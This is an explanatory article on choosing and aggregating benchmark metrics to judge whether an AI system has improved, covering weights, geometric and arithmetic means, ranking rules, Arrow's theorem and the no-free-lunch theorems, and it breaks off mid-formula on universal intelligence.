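# Choosing metrics to judge whether an AI system has improved, and the assumptions they carry

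## What does it mean to say that an AI system has improved?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has improved when it does better work than it did before, or than the system it replaces. Evaluators test this by giving the old and new systems the same work and comparing the results. The comparison is simple for a system with one job. For example, a spam filter has improved if it stops more spam and blocks no more genuine mail. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT do many jobs, including writing software, answering questions about symptoms and translating letters, and a model's next version may do some of them better and others worse. To say that the new version is better overall, someone has to decide which jobs to count and how much weight to give each.

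### Tasks, metrics and benchmarks

A task is a kind of work with an input and an expected output. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how machine-learning researchers build and use datasets, distinguishes two ways to define a task. One is to describe it; speech recognition, for example, is turning an audio signal into a written transcript. The other is to list examples, such as recordings paired with their correct transcripts. Claims of improvement are nearly always about the task as described, but evaluators can only test a system on a list of examples.

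A metric is a rule that turns a system's performance into a number, such as the share of recordings it transcribes without a mistake. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems, and a leaderboard ranks the systems by their scores. *Data and its (dis)contents* says that a benchmark task representing a practical use should match that use closely, with examples representative of what the system will meet there. A task meant to reveal a broader capability is harder to justify, because somebody must show that success on it relies on capabilities that carry over to other tasks.

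Even a percentage of correct answers can mean two things. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that evaluators who simply average their question scores may leave it unclear which they mean to measure. A system that goes from 60 to 64 correct answers on a fixed set of 100 questions did better on that set, but its score on 100 new questions has to be estimated separately, with a wider margin of error.

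### The general form of an overall score

An aggregate measure is one number computed from scores on many tasks. The most common kind multiplies the score on each task by a weight, which is how much the task counts, and adds up the results:

overall score = (weight₁ × score₁) + (weight₂ × score₂) + … + (weightₙ × scoreₙ)

The weights usually add up to 1, which keeps the overall score on the same scale as the task scores, but only the ratios between weights affect how systems rank. *Benchy* (2026), a proposal for a common language for writing benchmarks, gives the example of scoring a program that reads invoices. The invoice total has weight 5, and the invoice number, date, supplier and subtotal have weight 1 each, so the invoice total accounts for five ninths of the score. Multiplying all five weights by ten would not change that share. Other rules for combining scores can rank systems differently.

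A plain average gives every score equal weight, though it can look as if it uses no weights. *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual from the UK Department for Communities and Local Government for officials who compare policy options, lists adding up unweighted scores as a common misuse of a results table, because it implies that every criterion is equally important when nobody has established that.

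Anyone who uses the formula makes four choices: which tasks to include, how to score each one, what scale to put the scores on, and how much weight to give each score. These choices overlap. Leaving a task out amounts to giving it a weight of zero, and putting forty coding problems and ten medical ones into a plain average gives coding four fifths of the weight, even if nobody intended that. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents (systems that carry out work in several steps), instead averages the tasks within each of six occupational domains and then averages the six results. Human resources has 11 tasks and procurement and operations has 23, so a single human-resources task counts about twice as much as a single procurement task. A plain average over all the tasks would have given procurement about twice the influence of human resources. *AlphaEval* treats the domains equally because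 an agent ready for production needs competence in all of them, but that reason doesn't apply to an employer who only wants help with procurement.

Scoring rules contain weights of their own. A medical answer might count as correct if it names the right illness, or only if it also tells the patient when to go to hospital. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that do professional work, describes a benchmark called PRBench in which each criterion set by an expert has an integer weight from −10 to 10, so that undesirable content lowers the score. Other weights are implicit in the scoring formula. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks in which coding agents try to make software run faster, uses a formula that heavily penalises very poor results. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found that the ten tasks on which an agent did worst carried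 between 58.5% and 82.8% of the score weight, depending on the agent.

### An example with three tasks

In this invented example, evaluators score an old and a new system out of 100 on coding, medical advice and translation.

| Task | Old system | New system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| Medical advice | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Translation | 60 | 57 | −3 |

With equal weights, the new system scores 64 and the old one 60. A clinic that needs little code might choose weights of 0.1 for coding, 0.6 for medical advice and 0.3 for translation. The same test results then give the new system 8 + 33 + 17.1 = 58.1, which is lower than the old system's score, still 60.

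The new system is better overall whenever 20 times the weight on coding is greater than 5 times the weight on medical advice plus 3 times the weight on translation. If coding has weight *c* and the other two tasks share the rest equally, the condition becomes 20*c* > 4(1 − *c*), which holds when *c* is greater than one sixth. People with different priorities can therefore all accept that the new system is better for anyone who gives coding more than a sixth of the weight and splits the remainder evenly.

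The threshold also depends on the scale. Suppose the evaluators decide that a medical score of 50 is no better than guessing, and stretch the scale so that 50 becomes 0 and 100 stays at 100. The old system's 60 becomes 20 and the new system's 55 becomes 10. The loss has grown from 5 points to 10 with no change in the advice, and coding now needs nearly a quarter of the weight, instead of a sixth, for the new system to win. It therefore makes little sense to ask people how important "medical advice" is and use the answer as a weight. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) warns civil servants against this. A criterion such as safety may get a very high weight because the word sounds important, even where the best and worst options barely differ on it. The guide recommends swing weighting, in which people judge how much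 the move from the worst to the best level on each criterion is worth to them. The arithmetic also assumes that equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability, as they do on an interval scale, but there is often no assurance that this holds for test scores.

### What goes into a weight

A task's weight combines how often the task will arise with how much success at it matters. Let *p* be the probability that the next request is for a given task, and *v* the value of one more point on that task. The expected benefit of a system is then the sum of *p* × *v* × score over all tasks, so each task's weight should be proportional to *p* × *v*. The values of *p* form a prior over tasks, which is an assumption about how likely each task is to come up, made before seeing the evidence.

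Three people who accept every test score in the example can combine these ingredients differently. Each cell lists coding, medical advice and translation, in that order.

| | Expected share of requests | Value of a point | Resulting weights | New system's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40%, 40%, 20% | 1, 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 65.4 |
| Ben | 40%, 40%, 20% | 1, 6, 6 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 58.1 |
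| Chloe | 10%, 60%, 30% | 1, 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 58.1 |

Ana thinks the new system is an improvement, but Ben and Chloe do not. Ana and Ben expect the same requests, but Ben thinks mistakes in medicine and translation do more harm than mistakes in code, and no record of requests could settle that disagreement. Ana and Chloe value the tasks alike but disagree about what people will ask for, which is a matter of fact, so a month of request logs might lead them to agree. Ben and Chloe give the tasks identical weights for different reasons. If the logs match Ana's forecast, Chloe should change her mind and accept that the new system is an improvement, but Ben's view should stay the same.

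Companies can measure the frequencies by counting requests, but the counts vary widely from one product to another. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports data from OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, that put coding help at 4.6% of requests and practical advice at 28.1%. Anthropic found that 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chatbot's website, involved tasks from computer and mathematical occupations. The two companies use different categories, but the difference is large enough to change which system wins in the example. If coding makes up 4.6% of requests and the rest are split evenly, the new system scores 57.1 and loses, but if coding makes up 35%, it scores 64.4 and wins.

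Usage also changes over time, and even by the hour. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% to 19% of conversations, which Anthropic attributes partly to programmers moving to its interface for developers. In Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations shared by volunteers in the United States, about one conversation in ten is mainly about health, rising to about one in eight around 5 and 6 in the morning. Any such log, used as a prior, will also undercount tasks that current systems do badly and that a better one might take on, because people bring a system the work they already trust it with.

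Some benchmark designers use labour-market figures to estimate the value of success on a task. The survey *Work Agents* mentions one such benchmark, OmegaUse-OfficeVal, which weights each task by the human working time it takes or by an estimate of its price. This gives the weights a public basis, and the survey says designers must state where their weights come from. It also says the result is still a performance score and does not measure economic return. Working time is only a rough guide to value. For example, a pharmacist takes a minute to check a prescription, but the harm from a mistake has little to do with how long the check takes.

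### Dominance

Two systems can be compared without weights if one dominates the other, meaning that it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Had the new system scored 80, 60 and 61, it would dominate the old one, and no set of non-negative weights could reverse their order. Ana, Ben and Chloe would then have no reason to disagree about which system was better. If a third system dominated the new one, it would also dominate the old one.

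The Department for Communities and Local Government's manual, which defines dominance in the same way for policy options, says, "In practice, dominance is rare." It is even rarer when systems are compared on many tasks. Suppose a new system has a 95% chance of at least matching the old one on any given task, and that the results are independent. The chance that it falls behind on none of them is 86% with three tasks and 0.6% with a hundred. Real scores tend to move together, which improves the odds, but a lower score on even one task still rules out dominance.

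A dominance comparison also depends on which criteria are listed. When one option dominates another, the manual advises officials to ask whether the dominated option has some advantage that the criteria leave out. That advantage is often lower cost. The Government Analysis Function gives an example in which two of six options are dominated, but warns that discarding them would be premature because the table omits cost. Similarly, a new AI system that beats its predecessor on every task but costs ten times as much to run does not dominate it for a buyer who has to pay the running costs.

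An aggregate score alone doesn't show whether dominance holds. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* that aggregate metrics and lack of access to results limit understanding. With separate task scores, a reader can quickly check for dominance and, if it doesn't hold, choose their own weights for the tasks.

### Better for whom?

The weights depend on who is using the system. A programmer who uses it only for coding gives coding a weight of 1 and sees the score rise from 60 to 80, while a translator sees it fall from 60 to 57. If thirty of a hundred users are programmers like this one and seventy are translators, the average user's score rises by 3.9 points, even though the system has become worse for the seventy translators. Averaging over requests instead of people would change the result again, because it would give more weight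 to the people who use the system most.

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) makes the point using the economic concept of utility, the benefit that a person gets from a good. One practitioner may get more utility from a large language model with 95% accuracy on some task, another from a smaller model with 90% that runs faster. Because practitioners have different utility functions, no single ranking can satisfy them all. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore propose that leaderboards publish size, speed and energy use next to accuracy and let each visitor set the weights. The lack of such information was still a complaint in the interviews for *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists use leaderboards for language models. Seven of the eight participants wanted to see what the models cost. The sample is small, though the request is not unusual.

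Society's weights can differ from those of every user, because some effects fall on people who never use the system. Skill at writing fraudulent emails is useful to the fraudster, but a measure of social benefit would give it a negative weight. Individual and social benefits can also differ when the use is harmless. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million research papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not, but the AI-assisted papers, taken together, covered a range of topics 4.63% narrower than the other papers did. The same tools would therefore look beneficial if judged by papers per scientist and harmful if judged by breadth of topics. The study is observational, so part of the individual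 advantage may come from differences between scientists who adopt AI and those who don't, although it persisted when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers. Most of the data also predate chatbots, and the results for current language models are preliminary.

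## How does the rule for combining scores decide which system is ahead?

The formula in the previous section is a weighted sum of the scores. Evaluators also use other rules, and two rules can put different systems first even when applied to the same scores with equal weight on every task. In this invented example, three systems have scores out of 100 on three tasks.

| System | Coding | Medical advice | Translation | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Average rank |
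|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95 | 30 | 40 | 55.0 | 48.5 | 2.33 |
| Y | 50 | 54 | 56 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 2.00 |
| Z | 30 | 60 | 60 | 50.0 | 47.6 | 1.67 |

X has the highest arithmetic mean, Y has the highest geometric mean, and Z has the lowest, and so best, average rank. Z also beats each of the others on two of the three tasks, so it wins if evaluators compare systems in pairs and count the tasks each one wins. The arithmetic mean and the average rank put the three systems in opposite orders.

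### Exchange rates between tasks

With the arithmetic mean, the plain average from the previous section, a point gained on one task cancels a point lost on another, wherever on the scale they fall. X comes first because its 45-point lead over Y in coding is larger than its combined deficits of 24 and 16 points on the other tasks.

To get the geometric mean of *n* scores, evaluators multiply them and take the *n*th root. The mean depends on the ratio by which each score changes, so doubling one score makes up for halving another. A one-point gain therefore raises the mean more on a task where the system scores low. For X, one more point on medical advice raises it about as much as three more on coding. A zero on any task makes the mean zero.

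To calculate the average rank, evaluators rank the systems on each task and average each system's positions. The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, gives a system no points for last place on a task, one for second last, and so on up to *n* − 1 for first place among *n* systems. It always produces the same order as the average rank. In the example, Z has 4 points, Y has 3 and X has 2. Under both rules, a place gained on one task makes up for a place lost on another, however large the gaps in score. Z could raise its coding score from 30 to 49 without changing the result, but at 51 it would gain a place by overtaking Y. Many leaderboards use the mean win rate, which is how often a system ranks above a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the mean win rate gives the same order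 as the Borda count when no scores tie.

A majority comparison takes two systems at a time, and the one that scores higher on more tasks is ahead. A win on one task offsets a loss on another, regardless of the margins.

Majority results also leave out some information in the rankings. Suppose half of a site's users rank three models P, Q, R and the other half rank them R, Q, P. Every pair splits the users evenly. The same would happen if half ranked them Q, P, R and half ranked them R, P, Q, although everyone's second choice would then be P instead of Q. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) raises this problem for LMArena, a site that ranks models from users' votes between pairs of answers. LMArena's statistical model gives each language model one quality score for all users, so it cannot distinguish two populations with different tastes whose pairwise votes match.

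In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) question whether a high score on one task should make up for a low score on another. Of their eight voting rules, the Threshold rule is for people who think it should not. It picks the system that comes last on the fewest tasks, which is Y in the example. At the other extreme, the Plurality rule counts only first places and would suit someone looking for a specialist.

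### Averages of ratios

Evaluators often divide each score by a baseline system's score before averaging, so that tasks with large numbers do not dominate the average. In *How not to lie with statistics* (1986), an article on measuring computer performance, Fleming and Wallace warned that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions. The problem can appear with as few as two systems and two tasks.

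| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean of ratios to A | Mean of ratios to B | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 31.6 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 34.6 |

Suppose system A scores 10 on task 1 and 100 on task 2, while system B scores 20 and 60. If we divide each of B's scores by A's score on the same task, the ratios are 2 and 0.6, which average 1.3, so B is ahead. If we use B as the baseline instead, A's ratios are 0.5 and 1.67, which average 1.08, so A is ahead. The result changes because dividing by a different baseline changes how much a point on each task counts. B scores 10 points more than A on task 1 and 40 fewer on task 2, so it wins only if a point on task 1 counts more than four times as much as a point on task 2. It counts ten times as much when we divide by A's scores, but only three times as much when we divide by B's.

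The geometric mean avoids this, because changing the baseline divides every system's result by the same number. B's geometric mean is 1.095 times A's with either baseline or with none. Fleming and Wallace recommended it for this reason.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". He judged a measure by whether it matched the total time a computer needed to finish the work. In his example, three computers run two programs of equal size. The first takes 1 second and 1,000 seconds, the second 10 and 100, and the third 20 and 20. The third finishes both programs in 40 seconds, about 25 times as fast as the first. If the results are written as speeds, the first computer has an arithmetic mean about ten times higher than the others, and the geometric mean gives the first two the same score.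 Smith advised adding up the raw times before dividing by a baseline.

Smith's argument works because the total time is how long a user waits. AI scores sometimes have an equivalent. If each score is the percentage of one kind of request that a system answers correctly, and each weight is that kind's share of all requests, the arithmetic mean is the percentage of all requests answered correctly. The geometric mean has no such interpretation. But when a benchmark mixes accuracy with points in a video game, for example, there is no total for any mean to match. The geometric mean still ranks the systems the same way with every baseline, but that consistency doesn't make the ranking right.

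The geometric mean also depends on where zero is set. Suppose guessing would score 50 on task 2, and the evaluators subtract 50 from both systems' scores on that task. A then has scores of 10 and 50, and B has 20 and 10. Their geometric means are 22.4 and 14.1, so A is now ahead. The subtraction doesn't change the gap between their arithmetic means.

### Majority cycles

Ranks avoid these problems of scale because they stay the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. But they bring a different difficulty, which Zhang and Hardt (2024) illustrate in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* with an example of three systems, here called P, Q and R, and nine tasks.

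| Number of tasks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | P | Q | R |
| 3 | Q | R | P |
| 2 | R | P | Q |

P beats Q on six of the nine tasks, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five. These majority results form a cycle in which each system loses to another, so none is best. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet described the same paradox in elections.

Cycles also occur in real results. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports one on the formal logic questions in MMLU, a test of language models in 57 subjects. It compares three models on accuracy, answering time and length of answer, preferring faster and shorter answers. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. The researchers found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects when they searched through combinations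 of three accuracy and efficiency metrics. This shows that cycles are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how often an evaluator with a fixed set of models and metrics would encounter one.

The Borda count cannot produce a cycle, because it gives each system a number. In the nine-task example, P and Q tie with 10 points each, and R has 7. Zhang and Hardt then add a fourth system, S, which is worse than Q on every task. S comes third on the four tasks in the first row, second on the three in the next row and last on the remaining two. The order of P, Q and R does not change on any task, but Q now has 19 points and P has 16, because Q beats S on all nine tasks while P beats S on only six.

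### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule based on rankings can avoid every fault of this kind. His theorem carries over to benchmarks if tasks take the place of voters and AI systems take the place of candidates. With at least two tasks and three systems, no rule that uses only the ranking on each task can meet all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer for every possible combination of task rankings.
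- Coherent ranking: the answer puts all the systems in order, possibly with ties but without cycles.
- Pareto condition: a system that ranks above another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two systems depends only on how the tasks rank those two, so adding or removing a third system cannot change it.
- No dictatorship: there is no single task whose ranking always decides the overall order.

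A simpler version of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose there are three tasks, and the rule also treats all tasks alike and all systems alike. Whenever two systems split the tasks 2–1, the rule must then give the same verdict: the system that wins two tasks is ahead, the system that wins one is ahead, or they tie. If the tasks rank the systems P-Q-R, Q-R-P and R-P-Q, then P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each by 2–1. Either of the first two verdicts would produce a cycle, so the verdict must be a tie. Now suppose the tasks rank the systems P-Q-R, Q-P-R and P-R-Q. P and Q split the tasks 2–1, so they tie, and so do Q and R. P must therefore tie with R, but this violates the Pareto condition, because P ranks above R on all three tasks. Arrow's full theorem does not assume equal treatment of tasks or systems, and shows that only a dictatorship satisfies the other four conditions.

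A benchmark designer who wants to use rankings has to give up at least one condition. Few would give up the Pareto condition, since they would then sometimes rank a system below one it beats on every task. A dictatorship, where one task decides the ranking except when systems tie on it, can be reasonable. A hospital, for example, might rank systems on medical advice and use translation scores only to break ties. But a dictatorship defeats the purpose of a benchmark meant to cover many tasks.

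### Giving up independence from other systems

Most designers who use rankings give up the independence condition, often by choosing the Borda count or the mean win rate. MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into lists of numbers for searching and sorting, uses the Borda count. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models used the mean win rate on leaderboards built with its evaluation framework, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, but its newer *HELM Arabic* leaderboard (2025) reports mean scores.

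A drawback of averaging ranks is that adding a weak system can change the order of stronger ones. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on high-school world history by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, and then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude-3-Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude-3-Opus by one place on time and left GPT-3.5's rank on time unchanged. Gordienko and colleagues found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

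Adding a system to a comparison changes the order of the existing ones less often under some rules than others. Rofin and colleagues started with two random systems from GLUE, a benchmark of nine language-understanding datasets, then added the other systems one at a time and counted how often the original pair changed order. Over 50 runs, the pair changed order an average of 8.0 times under the Borda count and 2.8 times under the Copeland rule, which ranks systems by how many rivals they beat in majority comparisons minus how many beat them. The order never changed under the arithmetic mean. Copeland's lower count than Borda's came partly from leaving more systems tied.

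### Giving up the unrestricted domain

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must handle every possible combination of rankings. Real rankings may have enough structure for majority comparisons to avoid cycles, and *Beyond Arrow* tests whether they do. The "voters" in this study are the metrics within each MMLU subject, such as accuracy and answering time, not the subjects themselves. The results therefore apply more directly to conflicts between metrics, such as accuracy and speed, than to conflicts between tasks, such as coding and translation.

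The best-known structure is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if evaluators can arrange the systems along a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each metric ranks one system highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, single-peaked rankings never produce a majority cycle. With three systems, single-peakedness means the middle one never comes last. In the formal logic cycle, each of the three models came last on one metric, so no such line exists. On questions about human aging, a newer version of GPT-4 ranked first on accuracy, GPT-3.5 on time, and an older version of GPT-4 on length. The older GPT-4 never came last, and it beat each of the other two on two of the three metrics.

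Gordienko and colleagues also tested two other structures that rule out cycles. In one, every group of systems contains a block that each metric places entirely above or entirely below the rest. In the other, no two metrics disagree about more than one pair of systems. They checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on all 57 subjects. Single-peakedness held on every subject in 41% of the combinations, and at least one of the three structures held on every subject in 46.5%. Cycles can also be absent when none of these structures holds, and majority comparisons gave a coherent ranking in 94% of the individual cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

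The 94% figure depends partly on the choice of metrics. Four of the six were variations on checking whether an answer matched the correct one, so they naturally agreed. With three metrics of that kind, majority rankings were coherent in 100% of cases. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the figure was 81%, which is closer to the choice between a better model and a cheaper one. Adding models also made all three structures less common, and many of the tested sets had only three to five models, far fewer than a typical leaderboard.

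A designer can also do without a complete ranking. If there is a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one system still beats all the others. If none does, they recommend publishing the smallest group whose members all beat every system outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning problems. Forty gave a coherent ranking and 21 more had a clear winner. Of the remaining 19, 18 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set of systems. A buyer who only needs to choose one system may lose little without a full ranking.

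### Numerical scores and comparability

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings, so it does not apply to the arithmetic mean of scores. The mean always gives a coherent ranking, places one system ahead of another if it does better on every task, and orders any two systems the same way whatever other systems are included. It does this by using the sizes of the differences between scores, which assumes that a point on one task is equivalent to a fixed number of points on another.

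Zhang and Hardt compare this with an old dispute in economics about whether one person's satisfaction can be measured in the same units as another's. If scores on one task are more spread out than on the rest, that task can decide the overall order almost alone, which comes close to a dictatorship. Putting all the tasks on a scale from 0 to 100 doesn't fully solve the problem. If gains are easier to make on one task than on another, the mean rewards developers for working on the easier one. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case from a set of 46 Atari video games, where researchers divide each score by a human player's. AI systems score so far above humans on a few games, such as Atlantis, that these games dominate the mean, so many researchers report the median instead.

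A common remedy is to rescale each task so that the best system gets 100 and the worst gets 0, but this makes the result depend on other systems again. With X, Y and Z from the start of this section, Z's rescaled mean is 66.7 and Y's is 63.6. Adding a system W that scores 40 on coding and zero on the other two tasks, worse than Y on all three, raises Y's mean to 71.4 and leaves Z's at 66.7, so Y moves ahead. This happens because W lowers the bottom of the scale for medical advice and translation, which shrinks Y's small deficits on those tasks further. Fixed reference points, such as the score from guessing and a perfect score, would prevent this, but someone still has to decide that the distance between them is worth the same on every task.

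### Effects on published leaderboards

These differences between rules have had large effects on some published rankings. Rofin and colleagues applied their voting rules to GLUE and to SuperGLUE, its more difficult successor. On GLUE, seven alternative rules put the same system first as the arithmetic mean did, but often ordered the rest differently. The human baseline rose from fifteenth place to second under the Plurality rule, because people had the best scores on several of the datasets. On SuperGLUE, it came first under three rules. Researchers at the time were relying on the arithmetic mean when they discussed whether AI had overtaken people on these benchmarks. Both benchmarks are now historical, but the finding applies to any claim that a system has passed "human level" on average.

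Changing the tasks can matter as much as changing the rule. Dehghani and colleagues kept the arithmetic mean but recalculated SuperGLUE rankings for about 55 models using different subsets of its eight tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and nearly 60 different top threes. Most of the models were variations on similar designs, so many may have had similar scores, and the study does not show that a large lead would disappear as easily.

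To look for a general pattern, Zhang and Hardt measured diversity and sensitivity in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. Diversity is how much the ranking of models differs between a benchmark's tasks. Sensitivity is how far the overall ranking could move after changes that they considered irrelevant. For averaged scores, they replaced some of the correct answers on a task with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models without altering their expected order on that task. For win rates, they added weaker models to a comparison of the top 20%. In each case they searched for the combination of changes that disturbed the ranking most.

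More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96 for averaged scores and 0.61 for win rates when sensitivity was measured as the share of model pairs that changed order. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tasks disagreed a great deal, 54% of pairs could change order, compared with 12% on SuperGLUE, whose tasks largely agreed. Some correlation is inevitable, because no change of weights can reorder models that every task ranks identically. Whether the changes to averaged scores were irrelevant is also debatable. Randomising 90% of a task's answers shrinks the gaps on it to a tenth of their size, which has the same effect on the ranking as cutting the task's weight to a tenth. Someone who had chosen the original weights for a reason would not consider that irrelevant. The results are better read as a measure of how much a ranking depends on its weights. Even when at least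 half of the answers on every task stayed correct, 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard could change order.

The rule also affects how easily a developer can reach first place by training a model on the test questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a model would have to train on to come top overall, assuming it could come top on any task whose questions it had trained on. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks and results for 4,507 models, the typical model needed 22 tasks under the mean win rate, 13 under the arithmetic mean and 12 under majority comparison. On MMLU it needed 44.5 of the 57 subjects under the mean win rate and 16 under the arithmetic mean. The calculation holds the set of competing models fixed, but a developer who can enter extra models can also use them to change the order of the models already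 on a win-rate leaderboard.

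## Is there a neutral way to weight all possible tasks?

A benchmark designer who wants to avoid choosing tasks and weights could try to average over every possible task, and theorists have tried two ways to do this. If every task gets the same weight, all methods get the same average score. The other approach gives more weight to tasks that a short computer program can describe, so the weights depend on the choice of programming language.

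### The no-free-lunch theorems

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied methods that search for the best of many options by testing one at a time, as an engineer might test wing shapes to find the one with the least drag. A problem assigns a cost to each option, so with ten options and three possible costs there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible problems. A method is a rule that picks the next untested option from the results so far. Wolpert and Macready proved that for any number of tests *m*, any sequence of results *d* and any two methods *a* and *b*,

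Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*)

Each sum runs over every possible problem *f*, and P is the probability that the method gets those results. All methods therefore have the same average performance on any measure that depends only on the results. A method that always moves towards better options does no better on average than one that always moves towards worse ones.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains a matching result about learning with an example small enough to check by hand. Each morning, someone predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days, there are eight possible histories. The table shows how many of the three predictions are right in each history under two rules, both of which predict T on the first day.

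| Rule | TTT | TTN | TNT | TNN | NTT | NTN | NNT | NNN | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as yesterday | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Opposite of yesterday | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |

Each of the 128 possible rules gets 12 of 24 predictions right. This is because half of all histories that start the same way continue with T and half with N, so the earlier days give no information about the next one. The search theorem holds for the same reason, because among the problems that fit the results so far, an untested option has each possible value equally often.

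If evaluators averaged scores over all logically possible tasks, giving each task equal weight, no new AI system could beat an old one, or even random guessing, on cases it had not already seen. Evaluators therefore can't use this average to measure improvement.

### Why few people accept a uniform prior

Weighting all problems equally means adopting a uniform prior, under which each problem is equally likely to come up. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, the main criticism of this prior is that it assumes from the start that learning is impossible. For example, a uniform prior over histories gives even odds that the next breakfast will be tasty, even after a thousand tasty ones.

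If all possible problems are weighted equally, almost all of the weight falls on problems with no pattern. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this precise using compression, which means finding a program that reproduces the data but is shorter than the data. At most about one random string of bits in 524,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, but real datasets compress a great deal. Goldblum and colleagues also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks into images, then trained neural networks designed for computer vision on them. The networks still learned to predict the right labels. One learning method can therefore work in many real domains, because real problems share structure that most possible problems lack.

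The condition for a tie is also strict. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* states that all search methods tie on a set of equally likely problems only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling a problem's costs among the options always gives another problem in the set. Wing design problems are unlikely to meet this condition, because similar shapes usually have similar drag, and shuffling the drag figures would destroy that pattern.

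Wolpert and Macready wrote that the problems practitioners face certainly do not have a uniform prior. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, repeats that nobody should read the theorems as advocating one. Wolpert and Macready argued that knowing the prior is uneven doesn't tell anyone which of two methods to use, since the unevenness could favour either one. They added that the methods tie again if one averages over all possible priors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only moves the uniform assumption from problems to priors, where it needs just as much justification. They place the burden of proof on whoever claims that all methods are equivalent.

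*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorems against definitions of artificial general intelligence that cover every computable task. It adds that a system with finite energy does better by concentrating on a finite set of tasks. It also reports an objection from Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who hold that human brains are general because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The paper answers that real brains have only finite time, memory and attention. The theorems rule out a system that beats every rival on every conceivable problem, but they allow one that beats its rivals on all the problems people actually have, which is what most claims of general improvement are about.

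### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives simpler tasks more weight instead of weighting all tasks equally. It starts by informally defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent, which can be a program, an animal or a person, takes actions. The environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and gets a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, an agent that learns from earlier tosses will do better.

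Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program could simulate, provided that its total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same positive weight without the weights adding up to infinity. The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

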